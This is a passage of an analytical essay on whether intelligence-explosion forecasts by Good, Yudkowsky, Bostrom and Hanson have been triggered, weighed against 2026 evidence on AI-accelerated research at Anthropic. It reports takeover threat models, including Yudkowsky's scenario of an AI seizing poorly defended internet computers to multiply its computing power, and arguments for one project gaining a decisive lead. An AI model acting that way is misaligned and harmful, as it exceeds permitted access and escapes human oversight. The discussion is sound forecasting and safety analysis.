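Another concerned the speed of computers. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, and the processors of 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, twenty million times as many. Yudkowsky argued that people did not yet know how to use this speed for thinking, and that once someone found out how, high-quality thought might suddenly run at computer speed. This, too, could result from human research alone.

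A third possibility was a sudden gain in computing power. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. The AI then took over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rented a larger cluster, which gave it ten thousand times as much computing power. If that made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger system. Yudkowsky said this would not happen to an AI that was "just stupid". The AI had to be slowly improving itself already, so this route depends on self-improvement, though not on an explosion having started.

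The absence of recursive self-improvement so far therefore doesn't make the missing gear and the jump in thinking speed untriggered, because the record of AI that people have built is direct evidence about both. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a jump through self-improvement and, independently, a 30% chance to a jump through human discovery alone. The probability of at least one is 65%. If evidence rules out the jump through human discovery, the total falls to 50%, whether or not self-improvement has started. A forecast with several routes is harder to refute completely, but critics can test more of it before self-improvement begins.

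### The plan to build a self-improving AI

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In its early years it meant to build a self-improving AI. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky still wrote that "some of us" wanted to design an intelligence that could redesign itself down to its machine code. He thought the only way to make such an AI safe was for programmers with deep insight to build in a guarantee that its goals would survive a billion successive changes. He expected a small pool of programmers to be enough to teach it at first.

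The institute's plan is weak evidence that Yudkowsky thought his own team would probably succeed, because a large enough payoff can justify pursuing an unlikely success. Hanson made this point in November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, which hopes to improve its own tools in secret until it can take over most industries. He wrote that the gains would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor. Someone who values success at a billion dollars can reasonably pay up to a million for one chance in a thousand.

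The plan does show that he thought success was possible, and what he thought it would require. It makes sense only if insight matters more than resources, a small group can succeed first, and the resulting AI would then outpace everyone else's. Only the third assumption is about what happens after the trigger. Saying now that the institute's founders predicted only what would happen if self-improvement began leaves out the first two.

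The institute never built its AI, but neither that failure nor Yudkowsky's early dates settle whether a small group could have succeeded. Still, people who intend to start a process themselves can't treat its start as an outside event they had no view on.

### Bostrom's argument from speed to a single leader

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how long a takeoff would last if people ever built a machine of roughly human ability, and he treated when they would build one as a separate question. He reported surveys in which experts' median estimates gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and he thought they gave too little probability to later dates. The wait so far therefore counts very little against his conditional forecast.

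He analysed the speed of a takeoff with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

The system's intelligence, I, grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R, where O is optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of O. At the point Bostrom called the crossover, the AI's own work becomes the main source of its improvement, and from then on O grows with I.

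How intelligence grows depends on R. Suppose O equals the AI's intelligence, I, which starts at 1, and time is measured in years. If R stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles about every eight months. If each gain makes the next one harder, so that R equals I, intelligence rises by only 1 each year, and the first doubling takes one year and the second takes two. If R instead falls as intelligence rises, so that it equals 1/I, the formula gives an infinite value after exactly one year. Some physical limit would have to slow growth before then.

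The equation therefore permits an explosion but doesn't predict one. Bostrom had to argue separately that recalcitrance might be low near human level, where finding a single missing insight, adding hardware or giving the AI a large body of text to read could bring quick gains. He concluded that a takeoff, if it occurred, would probably be explosive. Researchers can measure how hard it is for people to improve AI today, but applying the equation requires knowing how hard it is for an AI to improve itself.

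A fast takeoff can produce a single leader because it turns a short delay into a large gap in ability. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one six months behind the other. If ability doubles every ten years, the leader is always about 3.5% ahead, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as its rival.

Bostrom compared possible takeoff speeds with the delays in earlier technology races. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If rivals are typically some months to a few years apart, a takeoff that lasts days or weeks will almost certainly end before a second project starts its own. A takeoff that lasts decades gives many projects time to start theirs, and one that lasts months may or may not end before a second begins.

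Bostrom's argument that one project would pull ahead is conditional throughout, and readers can fairly call it untriggered. Its trigger requires both the start of self-improvement and a fast takeoff. If self-improvement began but took decades, the argument would still be untriggered, but Bostrom's view that a slow takeoff is improbable would have failed. The argument also assumes that rivals cannot copy or steal the leader's advances during the takeoff, and that the leader is willing to use its advantage.

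### Hanson's counter-forecast

Hanson's forecast has the same mixture of parts. He extrapolated from three earlier transitions, to humans, farming and industry, which he thought had sped up growth by similar factors, and expected the next one to bring an economy that doubles in about a month. He described this estimate as "intended to be unconditional". It did not assume any particular innovation, although he did not claim that the growth rate would be the same whichever one came next. But the estimate describes growth after a new era begins, and the economy has not entered one since 2008, so this part of his forecast is untested too.

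His account of who would benefit is more explicitly conditional. He thought that emulations, detailed computer simulations of individual human brains, would probably arrive before AI designed from scratch, and he worked out what an economy of emulations would be like. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so critics cannot hold the absence of such an economy against him, just as they cannot hold the absence of a decisive lead against Bostrom.

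Other parts of Hanson's case are unconditional. He wrote that he could not recall a small team ever gaining sudden, disproportionate power by using its tools to improve its tools. He also denied that there was any theory of mind that would allow vast gains all at once. He compared minds to cities, which work well because many details are right, so no theory of cities would let a planner suddenly design one vastly better than New York. A single counterexample could refute either claim, and one could appear in any further year of AI research.

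Hanson also objected in general to forecasts that only a remote event can test. He argued that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions, and that people should first show an abstraction's value on cases close at hand. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used that rule to foresee the rise of human intelligence from earlier events. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The rule can therefore fail when something truly new happens, which is a reason to keep an untested theory in consideration but not to give it a high probability. The rule also applies to Hanson's monthly doubling, which he drew from only three transitions.

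### Which claims remain untriggered

| Claim | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion | Explicit conditional | Untriggered |
| Good: people will probably build one by 2000 | Dated forecast | Refuted |
| Yudkowsky in 2001: his team could surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020 | Dated forecast and plan | Refuted; he later disowned his work from this period |
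| Yudkowsky in 2008: a fast, local jump is likely at some point | Undated forecast | Open |
| Yudkowsky: an AI that can strongly improve itself will rise to near its hardware's limits | Explicit conditional | Untriggered if no AI has reached that point |
| Yudkowsky: programmers will not push AI smoothly past very smart humans without an explosion | Forecast with no trigger | Open to testing now |
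| Yudkowsky: gains will stay local if designs are incompatible | Conditional with two conditions | Compatibility is open to testing now |
| Bostrom: a fast takeoff would probably produce a single leader | Explicit conditional | Untriggered |
| Hanson: growth in the next era will double the economy about monthly | Undated forecast | Open |
| Hanson: what an economy of brain emulations would be like | Explicit conditional | Untriggered |

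Good stated the central conditional in 1965, Yudkowsky in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014, when none of them had a failed prediction of a decisive lead to explain away. Proponents who call it untriggered are therefore not inventing an excuse of the kind Tetlock collected. The defence becomes an after-the-fact excuse if proponents use it for Good's date, Yudkowsky's early timetable, the belief that a small team could start the process, or the statement that a jump was likely, because the forecasters made none of these conditional on self-improvement having begun.

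Yudkowsky also limited how long the defence can last. In his list of 11 December, he wrote that an AI would reach the point of strong self-improvement by the time it was slightly beyond human level and could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before then. He called this an upper bound. If an AI reaches that level and no intelligence explosion follows, his conditional has failed, even if its developers still describe it as a tool that assists human researchers.

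## Whether AI-assisted AI research counts as the trigger

AI companies now use AI to write much of their code and run some of their experiments. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and people use at least four. The choice matters because a forecast of what follows self-improvement can start to fail only once self-improvement has begun.

### Four thresholds

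The weakest definition requires only that AI help researchers work faster. On the blogger's reading of Christiano, Codex passed this threshold in 2021. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also defines recursive self-improvement broadly. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that he described it in September 2026 as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI".

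A stricter definition requires acceleration, meaning that AI measurably raises the overall pace of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, uses a version of this definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold for automated research by making, or expecting to make, two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain.

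Others require autonomy, meaning that AI can do the research without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a similar milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

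The strictest definition requires compounding, in which each gain in AI's ability speeds up the next by enough to keep the acceleration going. This definition is the closest to Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that improves itself strongly and sustainably, and to Bostrom's idea of an explosive takeoff.

AI need not cross these thresholds in order. Compounding could begin while people still choose every project, because research runs twenty times as fast if people do 5% of the work at their old speed and AI does the other 95% almost instantly. Autonomy could also arrive without compounding if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

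### What code counts and surveys can show

AI has clearly passed the assistance threshold. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

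In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has found much smaller gains by experiment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts the speed-up in METR's study of software developers at 4% to 20%. METR (2026) considers its own estimate too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

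The two kinds of estimate also differ in what they count. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so the fixes were probably worth far less than four years of an engineer's time.

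Critics have doubted the staff surveys from the start. In a LessWrong discussion opened by the user wunan, one participant dismissed an earlier Anthropic survey because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, said the survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". But METR also criticised Anthropic for considering only full automation and overlooking the danger that AI might speed up research a great deal before then.

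Counts of merged code support at least a moderate gain in researcher productivity. In one of METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that an eightfold increase in merged code implies, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. But doubling researchers' speed doesn't double the speed of AI progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

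### How well AI does research by itself

When the goal is fixed, Claude already does some research tasks better than people. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't show how much faster Claude could make real training.

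Anthropic has also tried giving Claude more freedom. In April 2026 it had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 combined hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

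Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher was about to make a bad decision, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in five were bad, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion about 29% of the time overall.

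Anthropic concluded that autonomy had not arrived and was not inevitable. It argued that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this kind of work well. If so, AI could greatly speed up progress before it has good judgement about which problems to study.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on acceleration comes from a study METR carried out inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

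METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main published measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

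When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR then asked how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If METR's share is right but the overall speed-up is only 1.3 times, AI's part falls to about 1.2 times, and if the overall speed-up is 3 times, it rises to about 2.4 times.

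Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The measurements also mostly cover tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

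According to Chan and Huamani, METR judged that AI could not yet make major contributions to the central parts of training a model without human help, although Anthropic's researchers had seen signs that this might change soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. An AI's capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so their growth rates add. If each supplied half of the old pace and computing power keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total.

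Finding those software improvements takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Under less demanding assumptions, Cotra gets a figure of four. She then raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements come first. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times, which is consistent with her estimate but is another self-report.

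The calculation also shows that a large gain for researchers can have a modest effect on AI progress. In the simple version, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would have doubled the rate of software improvement but raised overall progress by only 50%.

Bostrom's crossover, the point at which an AI's own work becomes the main source of its improvement, is hard to date because the answer depends on how AI's contribution is measured. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra, AI accounts for about 40% of all current progress, slightly less than the crossover requires. But if AI lets researchers do ten times as much, nine-tenths of the useful research labour depends on it, and by that measure Anthropic passed the crossover some time ago. Bostrom defined the crossover by the effort that goes into improving a system, which favours the second measure, but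 people also supply the money, chips and direction.

### Whether Anthropic has met its own threshold

Anthropic's policy requires more than a doubling of the pace of progress. The company compares its current pace with its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and with the pace it would expect without AI. It must also think that continuing the trend would probably produce even greater acceleration, so the policy's definition of acceleration includes some compounding.

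In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of Anthropic's risk report put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

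The company's position then changed quickly. On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra wrote that, on her reading of METR's assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

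Deciding early makes sense for a safety policy, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But someone grading a forecast needs to know when the trigger occurred, and an expectation can turn out to be wrong. If Anthropic's pace slows in 2027, its decision may still have been prudent, but a critic who started the forecast's clock on 10 November would have done so too soon.

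People could also disagree about what counts as a "doubling". Under Anthropic's policy, AI needs to cause only a substantial part of the doubling. Someone who wanted AI alone to double the pace would conclude that this had not happened yet, because the estimate of 1.7 is below 2.

### Reasons for doubt

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's main findings but describes an objection that he considers valid as far as it goes. Someone looking only at publicly available models could conclude that ability jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise improved at the usual rate. The acceleration is clear only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

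Fast progress also has a rival explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, notes that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error that companies had only recently begun to use on a large scale. If that is right, the pace should fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning already uses a sizeable share of companies' computing power. METR's data show no such slowdown at Anthropic up to October 2026, but a sceptic can reasonably wait another year for one.

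Anthropic's financial interest could be another reason for suspicion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", his term for recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Evidence of acceleration would therefore please investors. If this interest had biased Anthropic's public report in August, we would expect the report to overstate the acceleration, but METR thought it had understated it.

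These doubts mainly concern the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. METR's findings also surprised people who had no wish to believe them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates other forecasters often use, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. AI has therefore probably accelerated progress at Anthropic by a measurable amount, but it is uncertain whether it has doubled the pace.

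### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. Until then, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. On 10 November, all the authors forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would come close to meeting Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

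The revision came after Kokotajlo's version of the team's model missed badly. In August, it had given a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The authors have not settled what was wrong with the model, so they checked their new forecast with several simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent pace linearly gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Among runs of the old model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027, but it moved later when the authors also required a smaller speed-up in May.

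The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, so autonomy could arrive in 2027 even if compounding never starts. However, the revised forecast and Cotra's argument both rely heavily on METR's assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

This forecast is itself conditional, because its authors assumed that companies would not deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public on 30 November so that its safety measures could catch up. A company can keep developing models without releasing them, so this alone doesn't void the forecast. If companies did slow their research and 2027 passed without a Superhuman AI Researcher, judges would need to know how large a slowdown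 counts as substantial. The forecast also doesn't cover whether one company would be far ahead when the milestone arrived.

### How soon a lead should appear

A laboratory that progresses faster than its rivals should gradually pull away from them. An "old year" is the amount of progress AI used to make in a year before the acceleration. To see how quickly the lead grows, suppose one laboratory starts half an old year ahead of its rival, and each then progresses at a constant pace for a year.

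| Leader's pace (old years per year) | Rival's pace | Gap after one year | Time the rival needs to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 old years | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 old years | 18 months |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 old years | 3 months |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 old years | 15 months |

If Anthropic alone has doubled its pace, its lead should grow by about a year over the next year. People with access to unreleased models should be able to see this by late 2027. If its rivals have doubled their pace too, the number of months between similar models will shrink even though the gap in ability stays the same, and a critic who counts only those months could wrongly conclude that the rivals are catching up.

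A wider gap would still be far from a decisive strategic advantage. That probably requires the acceleration to compound, and a single doubling of the pace doesn't show whether it will. Suppose the pace has doubled once, and the next doubling requires as much progress as two years produced at the old pace. That doubling would take one year. If every later doubling requires the same amount of progress, the next two take six months and three months, and the pace would become infinite within two years of the first doubling if nothing limited it. If each doubling instead requires twice as much progress as the one before, each takes a year. If each requires four times as much, the next two take two years and four years.

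All three paths look the same for the first year, and METR has measured about one doubling, so its data cannot distinguish them. On these figures, if the pace in late 2026 is twice the old one, nobody could tell the first path from the second until spring 2028. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her warning applies if acceleration compounds, which nobody has yet observed.

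| Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | When a forecast that uses it goes live | What a missing lead would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Met | About 2021 | Only a claim that helpful tools quickly produce a decisive lead |
| Acceleration | Probably met at Anthropic; a doubling is uncertain | 2026 | By late 2027, the claim that gains stay with one laboratory |
| Autonomy | Not met | 2027, if the AI Futures Project is right | Within about two years, the claim that autonomous research leads to an explosion and a lead |
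| Compounding | Not established | After the fact, once several doublings are on record | Within about two years, the claim that an explosion gives one project a decisive lead |

The two-year limits come from Yudkowsky, who wrote that his argument would hold for a takeoff of that length. The years since Codex don't refute his conditional forecast, because he expected a slow period first and never predicted that AI assistance alone would produce a lead. Those years do bear out Christiano's expectation that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it.

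But proponents cannot reasonably reject every test until compounding occurs. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI slightly beyond human level would be able to improve itself strongly, so compounding was part of what he forecast. Treating it only as the trigger turns that prediction into an assumption that can never fail. Autonomy is a better trigger for testing whether compounding follows, and compounding is a better one for testing whether a decisive lead does.

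### Fixing the trigger in advance

Proponents and critics both have a motive to move the trigger. While no project has a decisive lead, proponents benefit from a strict definition and critics from a loose one. If a lead appeared, these incentives would reverse. A forecaster can rule out moving the trigger by giving a separate probability for each threshold before the result is known. A proponent might give a decisive lead a probability of 0.05 within two years of acceleration and 0.6 within two years of autonomy. If acceleration began in 2026 and no lead appears by the end of 2028, his penalty on the acceleration forecast is 0.0025. If he had given 0.6 for acceleration as well, it would be 0.36.

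The forecast should also cite a particular version of any definition it borrows. New versions of Anthropic's policy took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic's published list, which marks the changes. Specifying version 3.4 in a bet on "Anthropic's threshold" would keep the bet's meaning fixed even if a later version defined the threshold differently.

Whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred needs access to internal data and should preferably gain nothing from the answer. Anthropic should not be the only judge, because it controls the evidence and has a commercial interest in the result. The judge should use the pace a laboratory has achieved, not the pace it expects. The judge should also be free to backdate the trigger, since Anthropic has admitted to investors that it has failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A bet that counts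 time from the day of an announcement would allow too long for a fast lead to appear, and could miss one that appeared earlier.

The judge needs the same access to measure the lead. With Anthropic holding back its new models, public rankings could show a close race while one company was far ahead in private. They could also show a company in the lead only because it had released its best model first. The bet should therefore compare each company's strongest models, released or not, on tests the judge chose before seeing the results.

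## Premises that could be tested without the trigger

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how people would build AI before any AI could improve itself, and eighteen years of research have tested many of their claims. The forecast of a decisive lead depends on only some of those claims.

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn graded the debate's predictions that could be checked against strong evidence. 1a3orn worked from a single book of more than 700 pages, which made it harder to cherry-pick either man's best or worst forecasts. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whether a follower of Hanson or of Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened. By this test, Hanson did slightly better overall.

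The test is an informal version of the Bayes factor. Suppose Hanson had given a probability of 0.45 to AI arriving before brain emulation, and Yudkowsky 0.8. If AI arrives first, Yudkowsky is right, but the evidence favours him by only 1.8 to 1. The two men seldom gave probabilities, so a judge has to guess how surprised each would have been by the outcome, and judges who guess differently can reach opposite verdicts. One reader of the review suggested that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may never have been testable.

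### Hand-coded knowledge and brain emulation

People on the Cyc project write facts about the world into a database, in a logical notation, so that a program can reason from them. The project's founder, Douglas Lenat, had concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little. Hanson found this persuasive in 2008 and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky called most of Cyc "bogus". He proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a random string and seeing what the system could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would be able to do little more than count and check simple axioms.

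1a3orn gave this point to Yudkowsky, and nothing since 2023 has changed that verdict. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Cyc still had customers in 2023, and people can audit its reasoning more easily than a neural network's. But the leading models of 2026 learned what they know without importing Cyc's 25 million axioms. One commenter still thought Cyc was the right approach because language models could not reason or set goals, but that claim is hard to maintain now that such models design and run experiments.

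Hanson thought brain emulation slightly more likely than hand-designed AI to come first, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. AI is now far closer than emulation. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each connection behaves. Yudkowsky will very probably be proved right, but 1a3orn counted this as only a small point in his favour, because both men had given very wide ranges of dates.

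### Whether learning and improvements spread

Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble exchanging what they had learned. In 2008 research groups built very different systems, and nobody could buy a ready-made store of concepts and add it to their own. He thought even two AIs of the same design would form separate concepts of an apple, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many styles and then settle on a few, and that common designs would make sharing easier.

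Hanson was right about the designs. Nearly all the leading models of 2026 are neural networks based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. 1a3orn also judged that Hanson was right about sharing. Developers reuse parts of trained networks for new tasks and connect language models to vision models. They can also merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns.

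Two commenters would have given this point to Yudkowsky. One observed that developers mostly train each new model from scratch. The other saw no practical way for one language model to absorb another's internal representations. A third replied that averaging weights works for language models too, but generally only if the models share a starting point and the early part of their training. If the models were trained separately, the weight in a given position has a different function in each, so the average is useless.

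Developers get around this by training one model on text written by another, which doesn't require access to the other model's weights. This method, called distillation, was already popular with hobbyists in 2023 and is now standard in the industry. Yudkowsky was largely right that separately trained networks cannot exchange their contents directly, but wrong to think this would stop knowledge from spreading.

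Yudkowsky similarly argued that an AI could change its own code more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. 1a3orn judged this clearly wrong, because a better transformer helps any project that uses one, whether for speech, images or text. One commenter suspected that 1a3orn had missed the point, because Yudkowsky was describing changes that an AI makes to itself, while 1a3orn's examples are improvements that people make.

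Evidence has refuted the premise that different projects' designs are incompatible. The separate premise that a self-improving AI's changes would stay with its owner is untriggered, but Yudkowsky believed it because he thought designs were incompatible. For the second premise to hold now, a project would have to keep the changes secret or complete its takeoff before rivals could copy them.

### Algorithms and computing power

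Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than better hardware. In a comment that he and Hanson reprinted, he guessed that someone could build a mind about as formidable as a human's on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. He thought evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly and that slow neurons must make its algorithms inefficient. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it. Hanson wrote less about hardware, but he credited AI's successes mainly to cheaper computers, which let researchers apply old methods on a larger scale.

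1a3orn considered this Yudkowsky's most important mistake. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program trained on graphics chips, which made a far larger network possible. The computing power used for training then doubled every six months until 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times. Leading companies now train their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

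Some commenters defended Yudkowsky. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from being sent modern research papers than modern chips. Another recalled estimates that algorithms were improving faster than computing power was growing, but added that cheap computing may have made many of those improvements possible by lowering the cost of experiments. So even if algorithms contributed a lot, a team with one small computer might not have been able to make the same progress.

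A third defence was that running an AI takes much less computing power than training it, and that a laptop could already run a capable language model in 2023. Some models that fit on a laptop now outscore the GPT-4 of 2023 on many tests, but a 1996 desktop is still far too weak to run them. A model with 7 billion weights does about 14 billion arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. At 100 million operations a second, a 1996 computer would take more than two minutes per token. The weights would also need at least 3.5 gigabytes of memory, far more than the computer's 16 megabytes.

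Yudkowsky's guess about the 1996 desktop remains open, because some undiscovered design might still fit on such a machine and failing to find it doesn't prove otherwise. He later blamed AI's dependence on huge computers on the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than on a basic fact of computer science. He may be right, but anyone who forecasts what researchers will do has to allow for their limitations. The evidence has refuted his view that algorithms would dominate and that AI developers would not need large computers.

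### A few large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights separated the AI of his day from human-level AI, and thought one or two of them might matter most. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones. 1a3orn thought recent progress looked more like Hanson's picture, and cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, as saying that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

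One commenter replied that the transformer rests on a simple idea and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in its computing power. He predicted that within two to three years somebody would match GPT-4 with simple code and at most two new insights. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched it in late 2024 with much less computing power, but its technical report describes many refinements. How many of them count as insights depends on the definition, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave one, so this premise is too vague to grade.

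Yudkowsky has a stronger case on the related question of whether AI needs many specialised parts. Hanson expected that it would, but transformers have a simple design and handle a very wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued for this possibility in the debate, using the example that people design cars without a part of the brain for car design. 1a3orn searched the book and could not find the example. The closest passage is Yudkowsky's remark about AI for biological research, but that remark concerns versatility, which does not require a simple design.

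He has also written that simple systems gained more from extra computing power than he had expected, and that AI might reach or pass human level without the self-improvement he had thought necessary. This concession weakens his 2008 prediction that programmers would not push AI smoothly past the level of very smart people.

### Human knowledge and AlphaGo Zero

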